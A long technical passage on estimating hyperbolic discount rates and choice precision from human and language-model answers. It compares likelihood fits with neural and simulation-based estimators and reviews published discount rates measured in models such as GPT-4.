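|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 69% | 0.0071 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 75% | 60% | 0.0071 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 63% | 55% | 0.0071 | 0.23 |

Measuring k at several temperatures can test the prediction that it stays constant. If k changes, either the agent's answers are not single draws or its logit gaps are not proportional to V − S.

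Open-weight models allow a more direct test because their logits contain no sampling error, so any mismatch with a discounting model's predictions is a failure of that model. The 40 sampled answers in the worked example could not distinguish hyperbolic from exponential discounting. If the same two proportions had come from logits, the hyperbolic model would predict a logit gap of 1.75 for a third question, $40 today or $100 in 180 days, while the exponential model would predict −0.34. One run would show which prediction is closer. Buchanan and Foster's utility function explained 89% to 98% of the variation in logit gaps across portfolio pairs they had selected for precise estimation, but only 48% to 71% across randomly selected pairs. Part of the drop is probably because logit gaps vary less across random pairs, which makes the same mismatch a larger share of the total variation.

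Buchanan and Foster also require utility to be linear in the preference parameter, so that the value gap between two options always moves in the same direction as the parameter rises. Hyperbolic value is not linear in k. This is not a problem when the sooner reward is immediate, because V − S still falls steadily as k rises. When both rewards are delayed, however, a very high k makes both nearly worthless, and the gap shrinks back towards zero. For a choice between $60 in 30 days and $100 in 60 days, agents with k = 0.1 and k = 0.317 have the same value gap, so they are equally likely to wait if they have the same m. Researchers who delay both rewards to detect present bias therefore need several combinations of delays.

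Position bias can distort k considerably. Suppose the agent in the table always sees today's money first, and being listed first gives an option an advantage of 1.38 logits, the average that Buchanan and Foster estimated for Qwen3-14B in their main sample. At a temperature of 1, the agent would wait only 43% and 27% of the time. A fit that ignored position would give k = 0.0091 and a precision of 0.19.

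Asking each question in both orders and averaging the two logit gaps cancels the bias. Shuffling the order and pooling the answers is less effective because it flattens the curve, although it does not move the indifference point. With the same bias, a true gap of 2 logits looks like 1.44, so researchers who use this method will underestimate m.

### When the model reasons first

For a model that writes out its reasoning, the probability of waiting is an average over all the reasoning it might have written. If z stands for one complete reasoning text, this average is

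P(later) = Σ_z P(z) × P(later | z)

With an open-weight model, a researcher can compute both factors for any particular z by multiplying token probabilities. Computing the sum exactly is infeasible because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^1,000 possible texts of 200 tokens. However, the researcher can estimate the sum by averaging over a sample of generated texts.

When a model reasons before answering, the temperature τ acts on every token of the reasoning as well as on the answer. It therefore changes which arguments the model makes, and the result that τ affects only precision no longer follows. Suppose a model has two possible lines of reasoning. The first compares the sums of money and favours waiting by 0.5 logits. The second considers the uses of having cash now and favours taking the money now by 3 logits. The model chooses between these lines with a 1-logit advantage for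 the first. At a temperature of 1, it waits 47% of the time. At 0.5, it follows the first line more often and waits 64% of the time, so its majority choice has changed. Greedy decoding would always produce "later", which is the minority answer at a temperature of 1. Temperature can't change the majority choice of an agent that answers in one token, because dividing a logit gap by τ never changes its sign.

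Buchanan and Foster repeated their portfolio experiment with four models that explained their reasoning before choosing. The scale of the logits, which corresponds to m, rose in all four. The smallest increase was 4%, in Gemma 2, and the largest was almost fivefold, in Llama 3.1 8B. Estimated risk aversion fell by over 40% in two models and rose by about a quarter in the other two, so reasoning did more than make choices more precise. Position bias grew in all four, and in Qwen3-8B it switched from favoring the first option to favoring the second.

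### Fitting the frequencies instead

Researchers can use likelihood methods for models that reason, even though they can't calculate the probability of an answer. If they ask the same question 20 times in fresh conversations, with the same model version and settings, each answer is an independent draw with the same unknown probability P of being "later", however complicated the process behind P is. The number of "later" answers then follows a binomial distribution, and the likelihood formula for repeated answers applies as before. The only approximation is to replace the unknown P with a simple curve that depends on k and m. Researchers do the same with people, whose choice probabilities they can't calculate directly either.

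Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, fitted softmax choice rules to people and to language models with and without reasoning. The task was a bandit game, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. They describe such a fit as a projection, meaning that it finds the parameter values that best reproduce the observed behaviour without assuming that the agent actually uses the fitted rule.

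To test whether the parameters keep their meaning, they fitted the same rules to three algorithms that had known workings and did not follow those rules. The results were mostly reassuring. One algorithm picks the option that looks best except for a set fraction of random choices, and raising that fraction lowered the fitted precision, as it should. Another adds a bonus for options it has little information about, and the fit correctly gave a large bonus. But raising this bonus also lowered the fitted precision, although the algorithm always takes the top-scoring option, with no randomness. The fits also showed all three algorithms tending to repeat their last choice, although none of them is built to do so.

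A fitted k can mislead in the same way. Consider an agent that doesn't discount at all but demands 50 cents for every day it waits. Its indifference point implies k = 0.01 if it is offered $50 today, 0.025 if it is offered $20, and about 0.006 if it is offered $80. A researcher who fits one k to all the answers gets an average that depends on which amounts were in the questionnaire. Comparing the predicted and observed frequencies for each question would reveal the problem, which is easy to do with repeated answers.

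### Answers that never vary

Sampled frequencies are useful only if the agent's answers to the same question vary. Suppose an agent answers two questions 20 times each, always choosing $100 in 30 days over $80 now and always choosing $60 now over $100 in 90 days. The first result implies a k below 0.0083 and the second a k above 0.0074. Every k in between predicts all 40 answers, and the prediction improves as m rises. At k = 0.0078, the log-likelihood is −11.1 for m = 1, −0.15 for m = 5 and practically zero for m = 20, and it has no maximum at any finite m. Software will stop at some large number or at a limit set by the user, and neither is an estimate of m. For k, the answers give only the interval from 0.0074 to 0.0083. If the agent had waited every time in both questions, the interval would run from 0 to 0.0074.

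Mixed answers to only one question are not enough to give a finite estimate of m. With k at that question's toss-up point, m can grow without limit and the model will still fit both the mixed answers and all the constant ones. Unless some answers contradict each other, the data must include mixed answers to at least two questions with different toss-up points.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered coin-flip gambles to Qwen3-4B, which reasoned before answering. When they told the model to act afraid, it rejected every gamble, so they could not estimate how much more it weighed losses than gains. On their graph, they drew a line just above the highest gain-to-loss ratio that the model had rejected, which is a lower bound on the relative weight it gave to losses.

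Near-constant choices can also go unnoticed, because a statistical model can fit the data better than its alternatives and still describe the agent badly. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had language models play an employee who either works or shirks in each of 150 rounds. DeepSeek worked in 1.4% of rounds. A simple learning model predicted its choices better than the alternatives did, partly because each prediction could use DeepSeek's actual previous choices. When the fitted model generated its own sequence of choices, it worked in 66% of rounds.

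For open-weight models, the logits solve the problem, because the gap between the two answers' logits is finite even if the sampled answer never changes. For a closed model that answers in one token, a higher temperature may help. With a gap of 6 logits, the chance that 20 answers all agree is 95% at a temperature of 1 but 38% at a temperature of 2. Multiplying the precision fitted at a temperature of 2 by 2 then recovers m at a temperature of 1. If the model reasons before answering, this correction isn't valid, and adding questions closer to the point where the answer switches is safer. These can narrow the interval for k even if the model always answers each question the same way.

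### Answers that vary but do not track the delay

Other agents give mixed answers that have little to do with discounting. Tak and colleagues also asked several open-weight models to choose between smaller-sooner and larger-later rewards, with amounts from $6 to $85 and delays of up to 180 days. They then fitted a surface

P(later) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b_d × d + b_p × r)))

where d is the delay between the rewards and r is the premium for waiting, so that r = 0.5 means 50% more money. An impatient agent should have a negative b_d and a positive b_p.

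The surface has a simple link to the hyperbolic model. When the sooner reward is immediate, a hyperbolic agent is indifferent at V = S, which means A/S = 1 + kd, or

r = kd

A hyperbolic discounter's indifference points form a straight line through the origin with slope k on a graph of premium against delay. Tak and colleagues found the expected upward slope in Qwen3-8B, but the line sloped downwards in Qwen3-4B, as if the model needed less compensation for longer waits. No positive k produces a downward slope, but software that allows only positive values would still return a positive estimate. Most of the other models, including several that reasoned, did not show the expected pattern either. Agents can also ignore reward size, as GPT-3.5 did.

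The design may have contributed to the odd results. In one of the two question sets, Tak and colleagues cycled through the delays as they went up a list of immediate amounts. If they kept to the listed order, longer delays tended to come with smaller premiums, which makes the effects of delay and premium harder to separate. The second set used other combinations, which should have reduced this problem, and Qwen3-8B gave sensible answers to the same questions. The failures are therefore probably due in part to the models themselves.

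A model can also give mixed answers entirely because the order of the options varies. In another of their tasks, Tak and colleagues found that Olmo3-7B Instruct seemed indifferent between a gamble with known odds and one with unknown odds because it was mostly following the order in which they listed the options, which they had randomised. In a discounting study, such a model would look like a very imprecise agent with an unknown k, even though its choices may be perfectly predictable from that order.

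A researcher can detect most of these problems before fitting a model. If nothing else changes, the agent should wait more often as the later amount rises and less often as the delay grows. If it does neither, an estimate of k has no useful meaning.

### Many runs of one model

One hundred runs of a model are repeated measurements of one agent, not data from 100 participants. If the prompt and settings don't change, every run has the same choice probabilities and therefore the same k and m, and the answers differ only because of sampling. The likelihood is the same whether one agent answers 27 questions 100 times or 100 identical agents each answer them once.

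Sohail and colleagues fitted hierarchical models to 67 people and to seven groups of language-model agents, each with 49 to 100 runs of one model and prompt. The estimated variation between agents was close to zero in every language-model group. Most groups ran at temperature 0, but GPT-5 ran at temperature 1 and was just as uniform. The priors used for people gave unstable group estimates for the language models, so the researchers had to choose a more informative prior. They also tested whether people or agents with different parameters behaved differently in the game, but concluded that they could interpret the result only for people, because the language-model agents barely differed from one another.

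Treating runs as participants also inflates effect sizes. Asking GPT-4.1 to predict its opponent's move before choosing raised its average payoff by 6.3 standard deviations, whereas psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect. The standard deviation measures the spread between agents. If the agents are copies, that spread is only the noise that remains after averaging over 150 rounds, so a longer game would make the effect look larger even if behaviour stayed the same.

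More runs give a more precise estimate of k for one model with one prompt, but no information about how k varies across models, prompts or users. If a large model is more patient than a small one over 50 runs each, the study has compared only two agents and can't establish that larger models are more patient in general. Correlations between parameters across runs are similarly uninformative. Errors in estimating k and m tend to be related, so the estimates can be correlated even when the agents are identical.

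## Do neural estimators and simulation-based inference do better?

Likelihood fitting requires a formula for the probability of each answer, while simulation-based inference requires only a program that produces answers from given parameter values. Researchers run the program many times and work out which parameters tend to produce answers like the real ones, usually by training a neural network. Hyperbolic discounting has a simple formula, so researchers can use either approach, and the two give nearly the same estimates of k. The network is faster only with more than about a hundred data sets, and its estimates can be badly wrong for agents unlike those in its training data.

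### Training a network on simulated agents

To build an amortised neural estimator, a researcher draws values of k and m from a prior and simulates an agent with those values answering the questionnaire. Repeating this 100,000 times produces a training set of answers with known parameters. The researcher then trains a network to predict the parameters from the answers, usually by minimising the average squared error. Once trained, the network can estimate k and m from a real agent's answers in a fraction of a second.

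A network trained on squared error learns to output the posterior mean. Suppose half the simulated agents have k = 0.002 and half have k = 0.02, all with m = 0.1. Each agent chooses once between $80 now and $100 in 30 days. The patient agents value the later reward at $94.34 and wait 81% of the time, while the impatient ones value it at $62.50 and wait 15% of the time. The table shows roughly how 100,000 agents would answer.

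| Answer | Agents with k = 0.002 | Agents with k = 0.02 | Mean k |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Later" | 40,400 | 7,400 | 0.0048 |
| "Sooner" | 9,600 | 42,600 | 0.0167 |

The network's only input is the answer, so it must give the same output, a, for all 47,800 agents that answered "later". Their total squared error, Σ(k_i − a)², is smallest when its derivative, −2Σ(k_i − a), is zero. This happens when a is the mean of their k values, 0.0048. The same argument gives 0.0167 for the agents that answered "sooner". These are posterior means because 85% of the agents that answered "later" are patient, and that share is the posterior probability that k is 0.002 given that answer.

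No simulated agent has a k of 0.0048 or 0.0167, so the network's best estimate in this example is always wrong. The estimate also depends on the scale, since a network trained on log k would learn the geometric means, 0.0029 and 0.0131. These differences are large only because a single answer contains little information. The 40 answers in the earlier worked example determined log k to within about 0.06, and with data like that the choice of scale would hardly matter.

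The mix of simulated agents acts as the prior. If 90% of them were impatient, the network would learn to output 0.0132 instead of 0.0048 after the answer "later", even though the question, answer and choice rule are the same.

### Estimating the whole posterior

Neural posterior estimation trains a network to output a probability distribution over the parameters instead of a single value. For each simulated agent, the training procedure looks up the probability q that the network assigned to the agent's true parameters, θ, after seeing its answers, x. It then minimises the average of

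−log q(θ | x)

In the one-question example, let q be the probability that the network gives to k = 0.002 after the answer "later". The average loss is −0.845 log q − 0.155 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.845, the correct posterior probability.

In their practical guide *Simulation-Based Inference*, Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025) show why the whole distribution can matter. They simulate throwing a ball at some angle and record how far it goes. A distance of 13 metres could come from a low throw or a high one, but not from one in between. The posterior therefore has two peaks, and its mean falls between them, at an angle that could not have produced that distance. Something similar can happen with discounting, as described earlier. When both rewards are delayed, a moderate k and a very high k can make an agent equally likely to wait.

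Kvam and colleagues, who compared likelihood and simulation methods on the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, got a distribution in a simpler way. They switched off each node in one layer of their network with a probability of 0.5, both during training and when applying it. Running the same answers through the network 5,000 times gave 5,000 slightly different estimates, whose spread approximates the posterior. The method captures correlations between parameters, but it tends to produce bell-shaped distributions, so it would handle the ball-throwing example poorly.

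### What to do without a formula

Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) simulates agents from the prior and keeps the parameters of those whose answers match the real ones, without using a neural network. For example, keeping only the agents in the "later" row of the table above gives the correct posterior for that answer.

Exact matching works when the data reduce to a few numbers. In the earlier example with two questions asked 20 times each, only the two counts matter, and they can take 441 combinations. With 100,000 simulations, each combination would have 227 matches on average. The questionnaire's 27 items allow 134 million answer patterns, so a researcher would usually have to accept near matches. Deistler and colleagues explain that a strict tolerance gives an accurate posterior but discards almost every simulation, and that loosening it keeps more simulations but makes the posterior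 less accurate. The researcher must also define how close two data sets are. Counting the answers that differ would give close decisions the same weight as obvious ones, a weakness the questionnaire's scoring rule shares.

ABC can also use simulations to estimate the likelihood. Fengler, Govindarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Likelihood approximation networks (LANs) for fast inference of simulation models*, note that this typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 simulations for each set of parameters, and that a single analysis may consider tens of thousands of sets. The usual procedure discards the simulations after each estimate. They instead train a network to predict the likelihood from the parameters and the data. Researchers can then use the network's output in place of the missing likelihood formula with any ordinary fitting method.

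The first of these networks required about 150 billion simulations. Boelts, Lueckmann and colleagues reached similar or better accuracy with 100,000 simulations in *Flexible and efficient simulation-based inference for models of decision-making*. Their method, MNLE, learns the distribution of the simulated data directly, whereas the LAN method first estimates a likelihood for each set of parameters from many repeated simulations. Both groups worked with models that predict response times as well as choices. Even small changes to such a model can leave it without a usable formula for the likelihood.

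A learned likelihood is more flexible than a network that outputs parameters. It gives the probability of one answer at a time, so researchers can multiply the probabilities for any number of answers or add a hierarchical prior without retraining. However, they must run a new search or sampling procedure for every data set.

| Method | Work needed for a new data set | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
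| Likelihood formula | Search or sampling | The choice model has a formula |
| ABC | Comparison with simulations, often new ones | No formula, few parameters, data that reduce to a few numbers |
| Network that outputs one estimate | One pass through the network | Many data sets with the same design, and only a best guess needed |
| Neural posterior estimation | One pass through the network | Many data sets with the same design, and uncertainty matters |
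| Learned likelihood | Search or sampling | No formula, and the number of answers or the grouping of agents varies |

The choice probabilities of a language model that reasons before answering can't be computed, but simulation-based inference still requires a simulator whose discount rate k the researcher can set. Running the language model produces choices, but nobody knows which k they came from, so the researcher must write a simpler program to stand in for it. If that program is a hyperbolic agent with logistic noise, its choice probabilities have a formula and don't need to be simulated.

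### Kvam and colleagues' comparison

Kvam and colleagues tested the network on three choice models that have formulas, so that they could compare it with standard methods. For each model, they simulated 100,000 participants, kept 20,000 for testing, and trained a separate network. Each network took the 27 answers as zeros and ones, passed them through layers of 100, 66 and 33 nodes, and output the model's parameters.

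For the hyperbolic model, they drew log k from a normal distribution with a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 3. The median k is therefore 0.0067, and 95% of values lie between about 0.00002 and 2.4. The distribution of log m was even wider, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5. (As noted earlier, their text describes m in the opposite sense to their formula.)

They compared the network with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws parameter values in proportion to their posterior probability, both with and without a hierarchical prior. On the hyperbolic model, the network and both versions of MCMC recovered the true parameters about equally well. This is expected in theory because no estimator can have a lower average squared error than the exact posterior mean, so a network trained on squared error can at best match a Bayesian fit that uses the same prior.

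All the methods did poorly at the extremes, where agents give the same answer to every item. Given the questionnaire's thresholds, a consistent agent does this if its k is below 0.00016 or above 0.25, which is true of about 22% of the simulated agents. For these agents, the network can only output a typical value from the corresponding end of its training range.

The table shows how long each method took on a desktop computer, including simulation and training.

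| Method | 300 participants | 3,000 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 105 seconds | 120 seconds |
| MCMC, separate fits | 219 seconds | 2,033 seconds |
| MCMC, hierarchical | 225 seconds | 2,089 seconds |

Simulation and training took about 100 seconds of the network's total run time, regardless of the number of participants. If run time increases linearly with the number of participants for both methods, the network and MCMC take equally long at around 130 participants, and MCMC is faster below that.

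Kvam and colleagues then applied both methods to real answers from people with substance use disorders, their siblings and healthy controls. The estimates of log k agreed almost perfectly, but the estimates of log m correlated at only 0.55. Each question appears only once in the questionnaire, so the answers provide little evidence about precision, and different priors can lead to different estimates. Either method could be used to estimate k alone, but comparing the precision of two agents requires more data.

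### Identifying the choice model

The network did better at a second task, identifying which of three models had produced a set of answers. Kvam and colleagues trained it on 240,000 labelled simulations, and it identified the right model for about 70% of new ones, compared with the 37% for BIC and 51% for WAIC given earlier. The table shows how it labelled answers from each model.

| Model that produced the answers | Labelled direct-difference | Labelled hyperbolic | Labelled hyperboloid |
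|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-difference | 72% | 5% | 22% |
| Hyperbolic | 16% | 51% | 33% |
| Hyperboloid | 12% | 2% | 86% |

The network had an advantage over BIC because its training data showed which parameter values were common under each model. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), the paper for a software library, explains that a classifier trained in this way approximates each model's posterior probability. This probability depends on the model's average likelihood over the whole prior, so it already penalises a model that could have produced almost any data. With only two or three parameters, a researcher can calculate the same average by summing over a grid of parameter values. The result therefore supports comparing models by posterior probability more strongly than it supports using a neural network to do so.

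Improving the questions helped more than changing the estimation method. Kvam and colleagues simulated 20 to 200 questions with varied amounts and delays, including delays to the sooner reward. With these questions, a network that could accept sequences of any length identified the right model over 96% of the time. But both this network and MCMC estimated the hyperboloid model's extra parameter, s, poorly.

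The labels are less trustworthy for real people. The network labelled 550 of 864 people (64%) as hyperbolic. (The paper gives a total of 784, but its groups and its labels both add up to 864.) That share would be practically impossible if people behaved like the simulated agents. The table above shows that the network labels only about 51% of simulated hyperbolic agents as hyperbolic, and any mixture of the three models would give a lower figure. Real people must therefore differ from the simulated ones in their parameters, in how they choose, or in both. Kvam and colleagues note that the true model is guaranteed to be among the three for simulated answers but is unlikely to be for real ones.

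### Checking the estimator on simulated agents

Two checks can show whether a trained network works. Parameter recovery compares its estimates with the true values for new simulated agents. Calibration tests whether its uncertainty is right. If a researcher computes a 90% credible interval for each of 1,000 simulated agents, about 900 of the intervals should contain the agent's true k. Computing these intervals with MCMC would require 1,000 separate fits, but a trained network can do it in seconds.

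Kühmichel and colleagues warn that passing the calibration check does not prove the posterior is correct. A network that ignored the answers and always returned the prior would pass, because 90% of agents drawn from the prior lie within the prior's own 90% interval. It would fail the recovery check, so researchers need both checks.

Wu, Radev and Tuerlinckx (2024), in *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models*, ran both checks on a response-time model with 500 simulated data sets. The network was about as accurate as MCMC. On one parameter, its typical error was 0.113, compared with 0.115 for MCMC. The network returned an estimate for every data set, while MCMC failed to converge on 29. They also found that the standard network was vulnerable when the data were contaminated with observations from a different process.

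Neither check can reveal this kind of problem in advance, because both use agents from the same simulator that produced the training data.

### When the agent is unlike the simulated ones

A mismatch can be in the range of the parameters or in how the agent chooses. Kvam and colleagues tested a mismatch in range, using the direct-difference model, in the *Supplementary materials* to their paper. A network trained on a narrow range of parameters gave estimates within that range even for agents whose parameters were clearly outside it. Agents from the narrow range posed no difficulty for a network trained on a wide one.

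A wide prior is therefore safer, but *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) points out that broad priors generate unrealistic simulations that take up part of the network's capacity. As a compromise, *Don't Cut Corners* (2026) proposes adding some training examples from just beyond the edges of the prior and reweighting them so that the network still estimates the posterior under the original prior.

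A mismatch in how the agent chooses is harder to fix, because the fit can look perfect. In a simple example from *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025), measurements scatter around a true value θ, but the simulator adds a constant λ to everything it produces. The best-fitting parameter is then θ − λ, which matches the real data exactly, so collecting more data only makes the wrong estimate more precise. Position bias has the same effect in a discounting study. In the earlier example, an unbiased model with k = 0.0091 perfectly fitted the choices of an agent with k = 0.0071 that favoured the first option.

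Likelihood methods also give the wrong k in that example, but they fail more predictably. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) explains that, given enough data, MCMC with a wrong model still settles on the parameters that bring the model closest to the real process. ABC has a similar property, but a neural network has no such guarantee. Kühmichel and colleagues explain that when a network is given data unlike its training data, its output may reflect the training set and the network's structure, and may not be the posterior for any coherent model. According to *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), earlier work found that even a moderate mismatch can affect accuracy and calibration.

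One remedy is to make the simulator more realistic. Wu and colleagues mixed extreme values into the training data, and their network then tolerated far more contamination. For choices, the equivalent would be to simulate occasional random answers. Under the logistic rule with m = 0.5, an agent rejects an offer that is $30 better about once in 3 million questions. If 1% of its answers are coin flips, it does so about once in 200. If the simulator leaves out these random answers, a single one in the real data becomes strong evidence that m is low. The simulator can also include position bias, but the network has no advantage there, because the likelihood formula can include it too, as a constant added to m(V − S).

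Researchers can also check directly whether the real data resemble the simulated data. A network usually condenses a data set into a few summary numbers before making estimates, and Kühmichel and colleagues' software can flag real data whose summaries would be unusual among the simulated ones. This check depends on what the summaries preserve. In one experiment, *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) found that a network with only as many summaries as the estimates required could not detect that the simulated noise was wrong. Similarly, the total number of "later" answers contains much of the information about k in the 27 items, but it can't show whether the agent paid any attention to the delays.

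### Applying the estimators to language models

No published study appears to have applied a neural or simulation-based estimator to a language model's time preferences. Kvam and colleagues' results come from people and simulated agents, and there are several reasons to doubt that they hold for language models.

The range of k is the least worrying. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the questionnaire to four language models, which scored 0.0016 or 0.0025, compared with 0.013 for the human controls in the original study. Kvam and colleagues' prior easily covers both. But a prior based closely on human data would not be safe. If it is centred on 0.013 with a standard deviation of 0.5 on log k, and a model's answers give 0.0016 with a standard error of 0.5, the combined estimate is 0.0046, almost three times the estimate from the answers alone.

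The pattern of errors is a bigger problem. Between two and four of each language model's 27 answers disagreed with the best-fitting k. The simulator treats such answers as random noise, which would vary if the agent took the questionnaire again. With greedy decoding, a language model should repeat the same exceptions every time, so they reflect how it responds to those items rather than randomness. Some models, such as those in which Tak and colleagues found irregular responses to delay, depart further from the simulator. A network trained on hyperbolic agents will still return an estimate of k for these models, even though its training data included no such behaviour.

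An agent whose answers are effectively coin flips may be even harder to spot. Its answers contain almost no information about k, and Kvam and colleagues note that in such cases networks tend to give estimates near the mean of the training set. With their prior, that mean is about 0.0067, which looks like an ordinary human discount rate.

Repeated runs cause a different problem. Researchers often ask a language model the same questions many times, and it is tempting to put each run through the network and average the estimates. Averaging removes the sampling noise but leaves the pull of the prior. In the one-question example, an agent with k = 0.002 answers "later" 81% of the time and "sooner" 19% of the time, so the network's estimates average

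0.81 × 0.0048 + 0.19 × 0.0167 = 0.0071

The average stays at three and a half times the true value however many runs there are. A likelihood fit to 100 such answers, with the same two candidate values of k, would identify k as 0.002 with near certainty. To use the network properly, researchers would have to retrain it with the number of "later" answers to each question as input.

The network's speed is probably only a small advantage in studies of language models. A study of 12 models with 10 wordings and 5 temperatures has 600 data sets. On the timings above, the network would save about five minutes, probably much less than the time needed to collect the answers. Changing the prior, the choice model or the questions usually means training the network again, which reduces the time saved. In *CogFormer*, Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) trained a single network to cover many related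 models and designs, but they tested it on models of response time and choice, not on discounting.

The closest study of language models, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026), used a likelihood to estimate a discount factor from three models' choices in games of up to five rounds. The factor applies per round and does not convert into a k per day. In each round, the language model chose a number from 0 to 10 and was given the rule its partner followed. A program could therefore calculate the value of every possible choice and turn the values into probabilities, which MCMC then used to estimate the parameters. The fitted model also allowed for random answers and a tendency to repeat the previous choice, two likely sources of mismatch, without a neural estimator.

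In longer or more complicated games, calculating the value of every choice could become too slow. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, faced a similar difficulty in models of human movement. They trained a network to predict the best action for any given parameters, then estimated the parameters with ordinary Bayesian sampling. Training took 10 minutes, and sampling took 10 seconds for a typical data set of 60 trials. This approach keeps the advantages of a likelihood and uses the network only for the slow calculation.

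Testing neural estimators directly on language models would require models whose discount rates are known. Researchers could train models to several chosen values of k, as Buchanan and Foster did for risk aversion, then estimate k from the models' choices with both a neural estimator and a likelihood fit, using the same prior. Comparing the estimates with the known values would show how accurate each method is on real language-model choices. Simulated choices are a weaker test because they include only the quirks that the researcher already knows about.

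## What discount rates have been measured in language models?

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, estimated that GPT-4 valued a reward a year away at about a third of its face value. In tests of models from 2024 and 2025, the estimate was around 95%, and in a study of 2026 models, estimates ranged from 31% to 90%.

Each figure is the share of a reward's value that remains when the reward is delayed by a year. The studies report daily rates, yearly rates, discount factors or sums of money, which convert to this share as follows.

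| Reported quantity | Share left after a year | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic rate k per day | 1 / (1 + 365k) | k = 0.001 leaves 73% |
| Yearly rate r, compounded once a year | 1 / (1 + r) | r = 2 (200%) leaves 33% |
| Yearly rate r, compounded continuously | e^(−r) | r = 0.05 leaves 95% |
| Discount factor δ per day | δ^365 | δ = 0.999 leaves 69% |
| Present bias β with a yearly δ | β × δ | β = 0.8, δ = 0.95 leaves 76% |
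| Amount X in a year that is worth $100 now | 100 / X | X = $105 leaves 95% |

The result is most reliable when the study included delays of a year. Otherwise, it depends on the discount function holding at untested delays.

### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in 2023

Goli and Singh told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to assume they were survey participants paid in tokens. The models chose between 1,000 tokens in one month and a larger reward 1 to 36 months after that, which included interest at a yearly rate between 5% and 200%. Nine delays and seven interest rates gave 63 questions, which Goli and Singh asked in 22 languages at a temperature of 1. They collected 100 answers per question in each language from GPT-3.5 and 10 from GPT-4, and put each option first half the time.

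GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22% of the time. Its choices depended only on the length of the wait and not on the interest rate, so it was no more likely to choose the later reward when three extra years brought 27,000 tokens than when they brought 1,157. The amounts did affect its choice when both rewards arrived at the same time. Goli and Singh concluded that no standard discounting model could describe this behaviour and did not estimate a rate for GPT-3.5.

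GPT-4 did respond to interest, so they fitted an exponential model by maximum likelihood. Their choice rule compares the ratio of the two present values, whereas the logistic rule compares the difference. If r is the model's yearly discount rate, i the interest on offer, d the extra wait in months and μ the noise, the rule reduces to

log(P(later) / P(sooner)) = (d / 12μ) × log((1 + i) / (1 + r))

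The model is therefore indifferent when the interest rate offered equals its discount rate, whatever the delay. The table shows the estimates for two groups of languages. German, Mandarin and other languages with weak future marking allow the present tense for future events, while English and Spanish usually require a future form.

| How GPT-4 answered | Future marking | Yearly rate (95% interval) | Share left after a year |
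|---|---|---|---|
| Choice only | Weak | 1.72 to 1.95 | 34% to 37% |
| Choice only | Strong | 1.95 to 2.21 | 31% to 34% |
| Reasoning first | Weak | 1.21 to 1.37 | 42% to 45% |
| Reasoning first | Strong | 1.30 to 1.47 | 40% to 43% |

The rates near 2 are less certain than their intervals suggest. The highest interest offered was 200%, so by these estimates GPT-4 saw almost no offer that it would accept more often than not, and it waited only 16% of the time. Its indifference point had to be inferred from how quickly acceptance rose below that point, which means the estimate depends heavily on the choice rule. With reasoning, GPT-4 waited 34.5% of the time and its indifference point fell well inside the range of offers, so those estimates are more reliable.

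The language difference is in the direction Goli and Singh expected from research on human speakers. But it is small, about three percentage points of value after a year, and with reasoning the two intervals overlap. Individual languages differed far more. Without reasoning, GPT-4 waited 29% of the time in Malay and 4.9% in Russian. With only 10 languages in one group and 12 in the other, a few unusual ones could account for the difference between the groups.

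Goli and Singh concluded that GPT-4 was much less patient than people. The human studies they cite all found yearly rates below 1. To check whether the word "token" had caused the result, they repeated the questions in English with dollars and in Danish with kroner. GPT-4's yearly rate was 1.19 in dollars and 1.29 in kroner, so a payment delayed by a year kept 46% and 44% of its value, respectively. Comparable studies of people found rates of 0.04 to 0.3 in dollars (77% to 96% of the value kept) and 0.25 to 0.28 in kroner (78% to 80%).

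### Do larger models discount hyperbolically?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, focused more on the shape of the discount function than on its steepness. They offered models a choice between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times that amount after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted a logistic curve to the choices to find the multiple at which the model was indifferent. One divided by that multiple is the share of value left after the delay, and these shares across all delays form a discount curve. They then fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic function to each discount curve and compared the average absolute errors.

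GPT-4o's discount curve was close to hyperbolic and far from exponential. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, tended to fit a hyperbolic curve better and an exponential curve worse. Mazeika and colleagues describe this as hyperbolic discounting emerging with scale, and infer that larger models place considerable weight on the future.

If a hyperbolic function fits an agent's choices better than an exponential one, that is weak evidence that the agent discounts hyperbolically, because agents that use other functions can produce the same result. For example, a quasi-hyperbolic agent might have a β of 0.8 and discount by a further 1% per month. At delays of 1, 12, 24, 36, 48 and 60 months, the best hyperbolic curve differs from this agent's discount curve by 0.051 on average, compared with 0.075 for the best exponential curve.

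The trend with scale is also hard to interpret, because the two functions are easier to tell apart when discounting is steep. Suppose an exponential agent discounts at 5% a year, and a hyperbolic curve matches it at 30 months. The two curves never differ by more than about 0.01 over five years. If the agent instead discounts at 50% a year, the matching hyperbolic curve gives 0.52 at six months, while the exponential gives 0.71. The wrong function's error can therefore grow just because models discount more steeply. Mazeika and colleagues left out models whose choices did not produce a consistent curve, so the trend describes only the models that remained.

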